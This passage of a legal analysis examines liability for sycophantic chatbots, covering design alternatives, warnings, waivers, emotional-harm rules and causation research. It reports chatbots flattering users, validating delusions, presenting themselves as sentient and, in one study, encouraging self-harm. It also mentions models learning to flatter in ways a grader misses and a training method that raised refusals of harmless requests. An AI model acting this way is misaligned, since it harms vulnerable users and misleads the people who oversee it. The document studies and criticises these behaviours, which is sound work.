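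This is probably the best published evidence that a less sycophantic ChatGPT was feasible, because OpenAI measured the effect on actual users of the same service. However, GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not explain the whole improvement. A model trained against a grader may also learn to flatter in ways the grader does not catch. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, welcomes the reduction but warns that subtler sycophancy could be more dangerous because users would not notice it. An expert could check for this with human raters or a grader not used in training.

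Developers can also give a model a standing instruction not to flatter, which takes minutes. OpenAI did this on the Sunday before it withdrew the April 2025 update, but it says such instructions affect a model's output less than further training does.

### Training on examples and adjusting activations

A developer can instead train the model on examples in which it keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees. Jerry Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that simple synthetic examples of this kind reduced sycophancy. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) described AI agents that searched for better methods. The agents worked on ten kinds of failure, each in one small open model. The model for sycophancy was Qwen3.5-2B. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU and could not copy answers from a stronger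 model.

The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. They combined the results of three sycophancy tests using a geometric mean, which stays low if the model barely improves on even one test.

- Ordinary training on examples closed at most 6.0% of the gap.
- Adding self-distillation raised this to 18.7%. In one version of the technique, a frozen copy of the model answers a question without the user's opinion attached, and the model learns to give the same answer when the opinion is there.
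- With no restriction on technique, the agents reached 26.4%.

Most of the unrestricted methods also adjusted activations, the numbers a model computes while turning a prompt into an answer. Researchers look for a direction in those numbers that separates sycophantic answers from others, then shift the activations away from it. The winning method adjusted the frozen copy in this way and trained the model to imitate the result.

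The winning method's results varied widely across the tasks in the combined score. It closed 67.7% of the gap on feedback about users' work and 33.3% on the forum disputes, so the combined score implies only about 8% on factual questions. A developer's expert would point to the 8%. The plaintiff's expert would answer that the test used a tiny model and half an hour of training, and that the man needed an honest opinion of his conduct more than a correct answer to a factual question.

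### Changing the service around the model

A developer could leave its main model unchanged and send risky conversations to a safer one. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* describes an OpenAI update that routed sensitive exchanges to safer models. However, OpenAI had also retrained the default model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August 15, 2025 version of that model with the one launched on October 3, so the reported reductions in unsafe replies do not show the effect of routing alone.

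Routing depends on a classifier that recognizes dangerous conversations, which are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 11 conversations in every 1,000, of which about one would be dangerous. The ten false alarms may be acceptable if those users get a slightly blunter model, but not if they get a refusal and a crisis line number.

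Resetting or shortening long sessions instead removes some or all of the earlier conversation, which a model reads before each reply. A hundred messages in which it accepted the porch-light theory make it more likely to accept the theory again. The Raines cite GPT-4o's lower self-harm score in longer conversations, which suggests that length matters but doesn't show how much a reset would help. A reset could interrupt someone in distress or erase context that a user needs for ordinary work, and the man could restate his theory in a new session.

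A reset would achieve even less if the chatbot's memory carried the theory over. A developer could turn memory off by default or stop it from storing beliefs that show signs of delusion. The evidence that either change would help is thin, since OpenAI's post-mortem on the April update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), links memory to worse sycophancy only in some cases. An expert with access to the model could run the same long dialogues with memory on and off. That would be fairly cheap and would test a feature that all the coordinated plaintiffs complain about.

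### Whether the improvement carries over

Version B is useful to the plaintiff only if it also behaves better in conversations unlike those used to train it. Chen and colleagues found some evidence that such improvements carry over. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also did better on larger models and in nearly all simulated conversations, which had up to five turns. But when the researchers required the agents to propose more novel methods, the best one for sycophancy scored higher on the original tests and did worse in the simulated conversations, where it barely beat the untrained model.

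*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) suggests that the kind of training matters. Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. They studied misconduct by AI agents, so it is uncertain whether the same approach would reduce flattery.

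Other researchers are less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines a related method, in which developers train a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI before its final training. The choice of documents made little difference in realistic tests of chat and agent behavior.

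These findings do not make version B infeasible, since GPT-5 improved on live traffic as well as on fixed prompts, but they weaken any claim that a good benchmark score proves a model would have been safe for a particular user. Even a five-turn audit is much shorter than the hundreds of messages a day that the Raines describe, so the plaintiff's expert would need to test both versions at something like that length.

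### What users would lose

Less sycophantic models may also be less pleasant. Anthropic's judge model rated Mythos 5.1 less warm than Mythos 5 and more of a "wet blanket", meaning too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Anthropic reported a similar pattern for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, with markedly less sycophancy but slightly more wet-blanket replies. Many other things changed between these models, so the comparisons do not prove that reducing sycophancy made the models less pleasant.

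In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer, and error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The trade-off between warmth and accuracy was especially clear when users expressed vulnerability. A plaintiff could cite this result to argue that the developer should not have made its chatbot so warm. The developer could also cite it to argue that warmth and accuracy are hard to separate, although the experiment does not show that a model must become cold to be honest.

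Training a model to be less sycophantic can also make it contradict users needlessly. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that such training should preserve the model's ability to update. A model trained to resist pushback might keep repeating the wrong dose after a user quotes the label on her medicine. Developers can test for this by measuring how often the model accepts valid corrections as well as how often it abandons correct answers.

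Models can also become less sycophantic by refusing more. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents reduce ten failures at once in GLM-4-32B, a larger open model. The best method that met all their conditions closed 16.7% of the gap on sycophancy and delusion. Another closed 64.5%, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused harmless requests more often. Its average score for excessive refusal rose from 1.01 to 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers accepted no measurable increase, but a jury could decide that somewhat more refusal was a reasonable tradeoff for a much safer model.

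Users' preference for agreement makes these costs harder to assess. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that by April 2025 OpenAI had come to treat the rate at which people returned each day or week as an important measure. If a more honest model brought fewer people back, that would hurt the company but might not hurt its users. The training itself need not be expensive. Chen and colleagues used about 2,400 examples to bring an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's score across all ten failures.

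### What was feasible in 2024 and 2025

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, researchers had already measured sycophancy in language models and experimented with changing it. Ethan Perez and colleagues had shown in 2022 that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and Anthropic says it began testing Claude for sycophancy that year. Sharma's 2023 study measured whether five AI assistants changed their factual answers and feedback to suit the user. Wei's training examples also dated from 2023. That same year, Nina Panickssery and colleagues adjusted Llama 2's activations to make it more or less sycophantic.

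A plaintiff could therefore show that OpenAI had ways to test for sycophancy before launch and to try to reduce it, but it would be harder to show that those methods would have protected a delusional user. Ordinary training on examples of the kind Wei used closed only a few percent of the gap in the 2026 experiments. ELEPHANT and SYCON Bench, which tracks how soon a model changes its position over several turns, did not appear until May 2025. OpenAI introduced its own test sets for mental health and emotional reliance only with the October 2025 update. The plaintiff could reply that a company with OpenAI's resources could have created such tests earlier, since Perez was already using models to write tests in 2022.

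The case for feasibility is stronger for 2025. In its May 2025 post-mortem, OpenAI wrote that it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while." Its published rules for model behavior explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and it was researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of its checks before release. OpenAI had revised GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in five major updates since the launch, so it had several chances to add a test. Because of those updates, plaintiffs can also argue that the relevant date is when OpenAI supplied the version that answered the user, rather than GPT-4o's launch in May 2024.

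GPT-5, released in August 2025, showed that a large reduction in sycophancy was possible. The release came about four months after Adam Raine's death and weeks after Alice Carrier's. OpenAI must have developed the new reward before then, and its internal records should show when the reward first worked and whether anyone considered using it on GPT-4o.

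## Failure to warn and whether warnings work

A plaintiff who cannot prove that a safer model was feasible can still argue that the developer should have warned him about the one it released. The K.G.M. jury found Meta's and YouTube's warnings inadequate, so this theory has already persuaded jurors in a software case. But the developer can respond with a disclaimer, which helps users only if it changes what they believe or do.

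### What the plaintiff must prove

The K.G.M. jurors answered questions about negligent failure to warn. The strict liability version, set out in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), is nearly the same, but the plaintiff does not have to show that a reasonable company would have given the warning. The plaintiff must still prove that the company knew of a substantial danger or could have known of it from generally accepted science, that ordinary consumers would not have recognized the danger, and that the lack of an adequate warning was a substantial factor in causing harm.

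Requiring knowledge makes this form of strict liability more like negligence. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a company is liable for failing to warn only if it knew or had reason to know of the danger. Courts assume that a company knows what an expert in its field would know, so OpenAI could not claim to have been unaware of Sharma's 2023 findings on sycophancy. It could still argue that nobody in May 2024 had linked sycophancy to psychosis. That argument is weaker against people injured later, because the duty to warn continues for as long as people use the product.

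Publicity about sycophancy helps plaintiffs prove that a developer knew of the risk, but makes it harder to show that users would not have recognized it. A company has no duty to warn of an obvious risk, and after the GPT-4o episode in April 2025, a developer could argue that everyone knows chatbots flatter. But a user may know this and still not notice when a chatbot is flattering him. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which participants tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

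### Whether the user would have listened

A company is not liable if the injury would have happened even with an adequate warning. This is hard for a plaintiff to disprove, since nobody can observe how he would have reacted to a warning he never received. Some states apply a heeding presumption, under which the court assumes that the plaintiff would have followed an adequate warning unless the defendant offers evidence otherwise.

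Bexis (2014), a blogger on drug and device litigation who openly dislikes the presumption that a plaintiff would have obeyed a warning, found it in states including Arkansas, Kansas and Louisiana but not in California, Connecticut or Alabama. He found almost nothing on the subject in Florida. Where courts do apply the presumption, its effect can be limited. In Kansas it disappears once the defendant produces credible evidence against it, and the plaintiff must then prove causation in the ordinary way. In Indiana the plaintiff must still show that the warning was about the danger that injured him.

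Chatbot developers have unusually good evidence of whether warnings work, because they hold transcripts of how users reacted to earlier ones. Google says Gemini referred Jonathan Gavalas to a crisis line many times. A developer could present such messages as proof that a user ignored warnings. The plaintiff could answer that a crisis line number doesn't warn users that the chatbot tends to agree with them. The plaintiff could also argue that the chatbot may have undercut the advice in its next reply.

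What counts as heeding a warning depends on its type. Bexis distinguishes warnings about how to use a product safely from warnings about risks that people can avoid only by not using it. If the man with the suspicious neighbors says he needed advice to check the chatbot's opinions with someone else, he must show that he would have asked his sister and believed her. If he says he needed a warning that long conversations can feed delusions, he must show that he would have stopped or cut back.

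A plaintiff who claims both failure to warn and a design defect faces some tension between the two. He must prove that a warning would have worked, but his design claim is stronger if warnings do not work. The developer has the opposite problem, since it wants to argue that its disclaimer made the product safe and that this user would have ignored a better one. The plaintiff can reconcile his claims by arguing that a warning might have worked before he became deluded, but that only a better model could have helped him afterward.

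### Whether a warning can replace a safer design

The heeding presumption grew out of comment j to section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965). Comment j lets a seller who gives a warning assume that people will read and heed it. Courts in some states applied the same assumption in favor of plaintiffs, presuming that those who received no adequate warning would have heeded one. Plaintiff Magazine's *A warning about your failure-to-warn case* notes that California courts have not adopted this presumption.

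Comment j also provides that a product is not defective if it carries a warning and is safe for people who follow it. A literal reading would let a company escape a design claim by printing a label, even if it could easily have removed the danger. Comment l to section 2 of the *Restatement (Third)* rejects that result: "Warnings are not, however, a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design." A company that can reasonably design out a risk should do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. If it cannot, an adequate warning will normally be enough.

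The choice between the two comments decided the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was injured when a 16-inch tire exploded as he was fitting it to a 16.5-inch rim. A label on the tire warned against this and showed a worker being thrown into the air, but Martinez had just taken a 16-inch tire off the rim and believed the sizes matched. His expert testified that a stronger bead, the wire-reinforced edge that holds a tire to its rim, would have prevented the injury, and that competitors already used one. A Goodrich engineer conceded at trial that people may not see a warning but will always encounter the design. The majority refused to follow comment j and upheld the finding that the tire was defective. The dissenting justices would have held that the label made the tire reasonably safe.

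California courts also treat a warning as relevant but not decisive in design cases. In *Hansen v. Sunnyside Products, Inc.* (Sims, 1997), a case about a household cleanser, a state appeals court held that jurors may consider the label when they weigh a design's risks and benefits. An adequate warning defeats a failure-to-warn claim, while in a design case it is "but one factor to be weighed in the balance," according to the excerpt published by Alexi, a legal research service.

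Under comment l, then, the value of a disclaimer depends largely on the experts' dispute over version B. If version B was feasible, a disclaimer would not excuse the developer for releasing version A. Even under comment j, the developer would have to show that version A is safe for users who follow the warning. Martinez could have followed his warning by measuring the rim, but a user warned about sycophancy would have to judge, reply by reply, whether he deserved the chatbot's agreement.

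### What a warning could say, and when

A warning has to identify the right danger. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" concerns accuracy, and a post on the Oxford Uehiro blog questions whether it protects users even from the pitfalls of treating a chatbot as human. A user who takes it seriously may check a date but has no reason to suspect that the chatbot agrees with him because of what he said. A more useful warning would say that the chatbot tends to side with its user, so its agreement is weak evidence. It could add that some people have become delusional during long conversations.

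Even a good warning would do little in the terms of use. Few people read them, and the man accepted them long before he noticed the porch lights. A permanent warning under the chat box would stay in view, but he would soon stop noticing it. He could also ask the chatbot whether the warning applied to him, and a sycophantic model might reassure him that it didn't.

A user who believes his neighbors are plotting against him could get an alert during the conversation, when he needs it. But by then he would already distrust anyone who doubted his theory, and he might take the alert as a sign that the company was working with his neighbors. Warnings are easiest to accept before a delusion begins, but they also seem least relevant then.

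Warning someone else avoids this difficulty, since a parent can act on a warning that a child dismisses. The Raines allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of their son's messages and that nobody told them. But a developer can notify a parent only if it knows that the user is a minor and whom to contact, and a teenager who expects a notice may hide what he is doing. An adult would have to name a contact in advance, as the man might have done with his sister while he still trusted her.

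### A model of users who know about sycophancy

Some people have kept spiraling even after they suspected flattery. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, cite Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery. To find out whether such people were simply reasoning badly, they simulated a user who reasons perfectly. She wants to know whether a claim is true, begins at 50% confidence, and goes through the same steps in each round:

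1. She states an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her current confidence in it.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each of which points toward the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. With probability π the chatbot replies sycophantically, picking whichever report will most strengthen the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
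4. She revises her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They called a spiral catastrophic if the user ever reached 99% confidence in the falsehood.

A user who assumes that the chatbot is impartial multiplies her odds by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5, for each reply that supports a belief. Her confidence in a falsehood passes 99% once twelve more replies have supported it than opposed it, because 1.5^12 is about 130. If the chatbot is impartial, her chance of ever reaching that confidence is at most (2/3)^12, which is less than 1%. If it is always sycophantic, the chance is about half. Even at π = 0.1, she spiraled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

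Chandra and colleagues simulated a warned user as someone who knows how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies but not how often it is sycophantic (π). She treats every value of π as equally likely at first, then estimates π and the truth of the claim together. Her risk was much lower than an unwarned user's at every level of sycophancy, but it was still significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. It fell from 0.6 upward. She quickly recognizes constant flattery and ignores it. When the flattery is occasional, she correctly infers that the chatbot is sometimes informative, so she gives its replies some weight.

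In this model, reducing π from 0.8 to 0.4 would make an unwarned user safer but would apparently make a warned user more likely to spiral. Chandra and colleagues estimate from SycEval that π is roughly 0.5–0.7 in real chatbots. That seems too high, because SycEval also counts changes from a wrong answer to a correct one. If the true figure is lower, it is in the range where warned users remain vulnerable.

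They also tested a chatbot that never invents anything and flatters only by choosing which true evidence to mention. It caused fewer spirals than the chatbot that made things up when users were unwarned, but more when they were warned, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. In one of the experiments PsyPost describes, sycophantic chatbots similarly made people's attitudes more extreme mainly by presenting facts one-sidedly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) also distinguishes sycophancy from hallucination because sycophancy biases replies toward what the user already believes.

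The user in this simplified model has one yes-or-no question, no emotions, no illness and no memory of anything except the evidence. She knows exactly how reliable each piece of evidence is, and π never changes. Chandra and colleagues regard her as an upper limit on how well people could resist, since no one reasons better than she does. But she has no friends, newspapers or common sense to draw on, which makes her more vulnerable than many real users. Someone who started out thinking the claim very unlikely would spiral less often.

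The simulated rates therefore don't indicate how many people a real warning would save. Plaintiffs could still use the results: one with a warning claim would emphasize how much knowledge lowered the risk, while one with a design claim would emphasize the risk that remained.

### Experiments with warnings

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether warnings work. In the study, 2,610 people each had an eight-turn conversation about a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's conduct as justified. One group saw no banner, and the others saw one of three throughout the chat. The shortest stated only that the chatbot was AI. The next added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The longest also mentioned harm to relationships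 and well-being.

The shortest banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The warning about sycophancy reduced people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and their stated likelihood of using it again by 0.15, both small changes. But it did not significantly change how right they thought they had been (a drop of 0.08) or how willing they were to make amends (a rise of 0.06). The longest banner did no better. None of the banners reduced people's sense of being understood or cared for, which may be how flattery influences them.

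These results do not prove that the warnings had no influence. Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect worth noticing, and their margin of error allows for a drop of up to about 0.2 in how right people felt. They also tested ordinary disputes and short chats, not months of conversation with someone losing touch with reality.

A warning worked much better when the chatbot argued against the user. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with models instructed to change the participants' minds. Some participants first read a short notice saying that a developer or user can instruct a chatbot to persuade people and that it may present information selectively. The notice reduced how much their attitudes changed by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to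 60%). It did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally.

The difference probably has more to do with whether the argument opposes or supports people's existing views than with the topic. Most of Orchinik and Rand's participants were defending a view they already held, and the notice gave them another reason to keep it. A warning about sycophancy has to make people doubt a chatbot that agrees with them. Ibrahim and colleagues cite another experiment on political discussions in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused.

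General disclaimers about reliability have had mixed results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants received AI advice on logic questions from a law school admission test and on estimating numbers from images. A permanent disclaimer helped them decide when to trust the advice on the logic questions but not on the images. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that the study had 400 participants and that, in some conditions, they became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have. The study tested three interventions, so the disclaimer may not have caused that overconfidence.

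Reminders that a chatbot is not human could do harm. California's SB 243 and a New York law require them in some circumstances, but Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in an opinion paper that users of companion chatbots already know they are not talking to a human. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the two researchers think a reminder may make an isolated person feel more alone and, in the most extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts.

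Users' accounts support part of the argument. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) wrote that talking to an AI made her sad because she felt she had no one else. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a man who knew his companion was a program and still worried about what would become of her without him. Both users remained attached while knowing the facts a reminder would supply, though neither account shows that a reminder caused the distress.

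### Waivers and terms of use

Terms of use can contain warnings, but developers also use them to limit what users can recover. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI cited terms that barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and told users not to rely on its output as their sole source of truth. Such terms can support a misuse defense even if they don't waive any claims. A waiver goes further because the user gives up a claim in advance.

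Waivers rarely defeat product liability claims for personal injury. Section 18 of the *Restatement (Third)* prevents sellers of new products from using contract terms to bar or reduce such claims. In *Westlye v. Look Sports* (1993), a California appeals court refused to let a ski shop's rental agreement block an injured skier's strict liability claim over his bindings.

Developers' terms of service would protect them more if courts classified chatbots as services and left plaintiffs with negligence claims. California courts often enforce releases of liability for ordinary negligence, especially for sports. But under *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a release generally cannot cover gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care. Section 1668 of the Civil Code also forbids contracts that excuse a party's own fraud or willful injury. A plaintiff who proves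 that a company ignored its own safety tests might therefore overcome the release.

Minors can usually cancel their contracts. Section 6710 of California's Family Code lets them do so before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterward, and if a minor dies within that period, the heirs or the estate's representative may cancel instead. But in *E.K.D. v. Facebook* (2012), a federal judge in Illinois held that teenagers who kept using Facebook could not reject the clause specifying where they had to sue. An adult who becomes delusional is in a weaker position than a minor, because he was probably well when he accepted the terms.

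After a death, the effect of the terms depends on who is suing. The estate is generally bound by whatever the user agreed to, but relatives who sue for wrongful death did not sign anything. In *Daniels v. Sunrise Senior Living* (2013), a California appeals court held that a care home's arbitration clause did not bind a resident's daughter in her wrongful-death claim. A valid release can still block relatives' claims. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), another California appeals court held that a scuba student's release defeated his parents' negligence claim, because by accepting the risk he had relieved the organizers of their duty to him.

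That reasoning would not apply to people a user harms. Stein-Erik Soelberg could accept risks to himself by agreeing to OpenAI's terms, but not risks to his mother.

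## Psychological injury and proof of its cause

A plaintiff who proves that a chatbot was defective must also have suffered a kind of harm that courts compensate, and must prove that the defect caused it. When a user has died, the dispute is mostly about whether the defect caused the death. A user who became delusional and then recovered may have trouble with both requirements.

### When courts compensate emotional harm

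A driver who carelessly breaks a pedestrian's leg must also pay for the anxiety that follows, but if he only frightens her, she may get nothing. Writing for the District of Columbia's highest court in *Hedgepeth v. Whitman Walker Clinic*, Ruiz (2011) explained that judges worried that people might invent or exaggerate purely emotional harm, that its nature and extent were hard to prove or disprove, and that liability for it might have no limit. Rabin (2009) notes that fear of a flood of lawsuits was widespread in American tort law in the early 20th century.

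States now let people recover for emotional harm under several different rules:

- Under the impact rule, something must have touched the plaintiff, however slightly. In the District of Columbia, gauze that remained in a patient's body after a procedure was once enough.
- Under the zone-of-danger rule, the plaintiff must have been at risk of physical harm and afraid for her own safety. The District's courts allowed a claim by someone who might have eaten a worm in her food, but not by patients who learned that a technician had swapped their pain medication for saline.
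- Under bystander rules, someone who sees a close relative suffer an injury can recover. California's version, from *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), requires the relative to be at the scene and to understand what is happening.
- In a direct-victim case, the defendant owed the plaintiff personally a duty to avoid causing emotional harm.

The American Law Institute collected these rules in 2012 in a part of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on physical and emotional harm. Section 46 covers intentional infliction of emotional distress, the claim Judge Conway dismissed in *Garcia*. Section 47 covers carelessness toward the plaintiff, and section 48 covers bystanders. A plaintiff generally cannot recover for purely emotional harm caused by carelessness, even if the harm was foreseeable. Section 47 makes exceptions for people in immediate physical danger and for certain activities and relationships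 in which carelessness is especially likely to cause serious emotional harm.

Suppose the man with the suspicious neighbors becomes psychotic, spends three weeks in a hospital and loses his job. Nothing struck him, and reading the replies put him in no physical danger, so he cannot use the impact or zone-of-danger rules. His best chance is the special-relationship exception, which the court adopted in *Hedgepeth*. A clinic had wrongly told Terry Hedgepeth that he had HIV. He believed it for five years and became severely depressed. The court let him sue because a patient's emotional well-being is necessarily at stake in an HIV test, and a careless mistake is especially likely to cause serious distress.

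A companion app whose developer markets it as a friend fits that description fairly well. A general assistant that most people use for emails and homework fits it less well, although a plaintiff could argue that the relationship changed once he began confiding in the assistant. Ruiz was also reassured that a special relationship limits liability to identifiable people. A chatbot's users are identifiable too, but OpenAI has hundreds of millions of them, so this limit may not reassure a judge worried about unlimited liability.

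Courts have dealt with people who carelessly strengthen someone's false beliefs. In *Roberts v. Salmi* (2014), a Michigan appeals court held that a therapist owes a patient's parents a duty not to use techniques that give the patient false memories of sexual abuse. That duty protected the people the patient falsely accused, so the man's sister or neighbors might also cite the case. The developer would answer that it never undertook to treat anyone.

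California no longer requires a physical injury. But according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1620. Negligence* (2025), the state's supreme court has allowed direct-victim claims in only three situations: the mishandling of corpses, the misdiagnosis of a disease that could harm someone else, and the breach of a duty arising from an existing relationship. The man would have to rely on his relationship with the developer. He would also have to show distress so serious that an ordinary, reasonable person could not cope with it. The K.G.M. verdict is encouraging for him because the jury awarded damages to a plaintiff whose injuries were mainly psychological.

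### The gambling cases

New York law is stricter. In *De Leon v. DraftKings*, three sports bettors said that the company's app had made them gambling addicts, and that one of them had become suicidal and lost his home and family. Judge Denise Cote dismissed their product liability claims in December 2025 because none of the bettors alleged a physical injury. Kilpatrick's *Southern District of New York rejects addiction and consumer fraud claims* quotes her conclusion that the plaintiffs had cited no authority for treating mental illness, "although real and severe," as an injury that tort law protects against on its own. None of New York's three narrow exceptions to this rule applied.

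A user who sued in New York over a delusion would face the same objection. Cote's ruling does not bind other judges, but its reasoning applies to psychosis as plainly as to addiction. The European Union's new product liability rules, by contrast, cover medically recognized psychological damage.

Consumer-protection claims did not help the bettors either. DraftKings had "VIP Hosts" who urged individual customers to keep betting. When one customer told his host that he was behind on his bills, the host replied with another promotion. The New York statute requires conduct aimed at consumers at large, and Cote reasoned that such personal messages did not qualify. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot's flattery, which is at least as personal as a host's text message. Tushnet (2025), in *reasonable consumers read promotion terms on a gambling app, court rules*, remarks that this reasoning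 is very promising for companies that want to avoid liability for whatever their AI produces.

In March 2026 a federal judge in Philadelphia, Joseph Leeson, also dismissed a proposed class action by gamblers. According to Times Observer's *DraftKings has no duty to protect addicts court rules* (2026), he held that DraftKings owed compulsive gamblers no duty of care, and that it was up to the state legislature to decide whether to create one. He added that the app, the loyalty program and the promotions were not a single product. Cote similarly thought the New York plaintiffs were trying to get around the legislature's decision to legalize online betting. Chatbot plaintiffs can answer that no legislature has made a comparable decision about sycophancy. That may help them establish a duty, but it does not help them meet Cote's requirement of a physical injury.

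### From death to worse judgment

The limits on claims for emotional harm do not prevent relatives from suing for wrongful death, though in California they cannot recover damages for their own grief. A mother who learns of her son's death an hour later usually cannot add a bystander claim. In *Thing*, the plaintiff was nearby and ran to her injured child, but she lost because she had not seen the car hit him.

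The table ranks the harms that plaintiffs and researchers associate with sycophancy, roughly from most to least severe.

| Harm | Prospects of recovery |
|---|---|
| Death of the user or of someone the user attacks | Wrongful-death claims are available; the main dispute is over the cause |
| Bodily injury | Damages are available, including for the distress that accompanies the injury |
| Psychosis or mania without bodily injury | Possible under a special-relationship rule; not under Judge Cote's reading of New York law |
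| Dependence and isolation | Same obstacles, and the harm is harder to prove serious |
| Lost savings, job or marriage | Usually only as a consequence of another injury that courts compensate |
| Worse judgment and quarrels that users never repair | Almost none |

The harms at the bottom may be real and much more common than those at the top. Knox and colleagues include reduced autonomy and poorer human relationships among the basic harms that AI companions might cause, although they present the causal links as hypotheses. A user cannot sue merely because a chatbot made him more stubborn, so a developer would pay nothing even if its chatbot did this to millions of people.

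### Whether sycophancy can cause such harm

A plaintiff needs evidence of both general causation, that something can cause a given kind of harm, and specific causation, that it harmed this plaintiff. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), which takes the defendants' side, compares the dispute over causation to those in tobacco and drug cases, where evidence that a product was risky did not prove that it had made a particular person ill.

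Myra Cheng and colleagues have the strongest evidence of general causation, but for the mildest harm in the table. Their experiments on personal conflicts, first released in 2025, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. They compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Some participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply, while about 800 others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In each experiment, they randomly assigned participants to receive sycophantic or non-sycophantic advice.

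After the live conversations, people who had talked with the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the comparison group did, and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The differences were larger in the imagined disputes, at about 62% and 28%. Because Cheng and colleagues assigned the advice at random, they can attribute these differences to the advice rather than to the kind of people who seek flattery.

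They measured opinions and intentions immediately after a brief exchange, not what people later did, so their results do not show that sycophancy causes mental illness. The comparison group also talked with a chatbot, and part of the gap may come from that chatbot persuading people they were wrong. The best causal evidence therefore concerns a harm for which almost no court would award damages. No one could ethically run the same experiment on psychosis, and Chandra's simulation of delusional spiraling shows only that such a process is possible in principle.

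Researchers have instead studied people who say that chatbots harmed them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 types of message and had a Gemini model label the logs. They checked a sample of 560 labels themselves and agreed with 77.9% of them.

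According to the labels, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and in all but one log the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Messages that expressed romantic interest preceded conversations that were, on average, more than twice as long. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

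Other figures are less certain. The paper gives the share of sycophantic chatbot messages as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another, and the rate at which chatbots encouraged violent thoughts as both 17% and 33%. It also defines sycophancy broadly enough to include summarizing what the user has just written, which a good therapist also does. These summaries made up 36.3% of chatbot messages.

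The main weakness is that Moore and colleagues had no comparison group. They recruited people who reported psychological harm and excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so they could not estimate how often chatbot users become deluded or tell whether chatbots flattered healthy users just as often. The order of events is also uncertain. A person who is becoming psychotic may sleep less, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night, in which case the illness would explain the long conversations. The chatbot's replies could still have made the illness worse.

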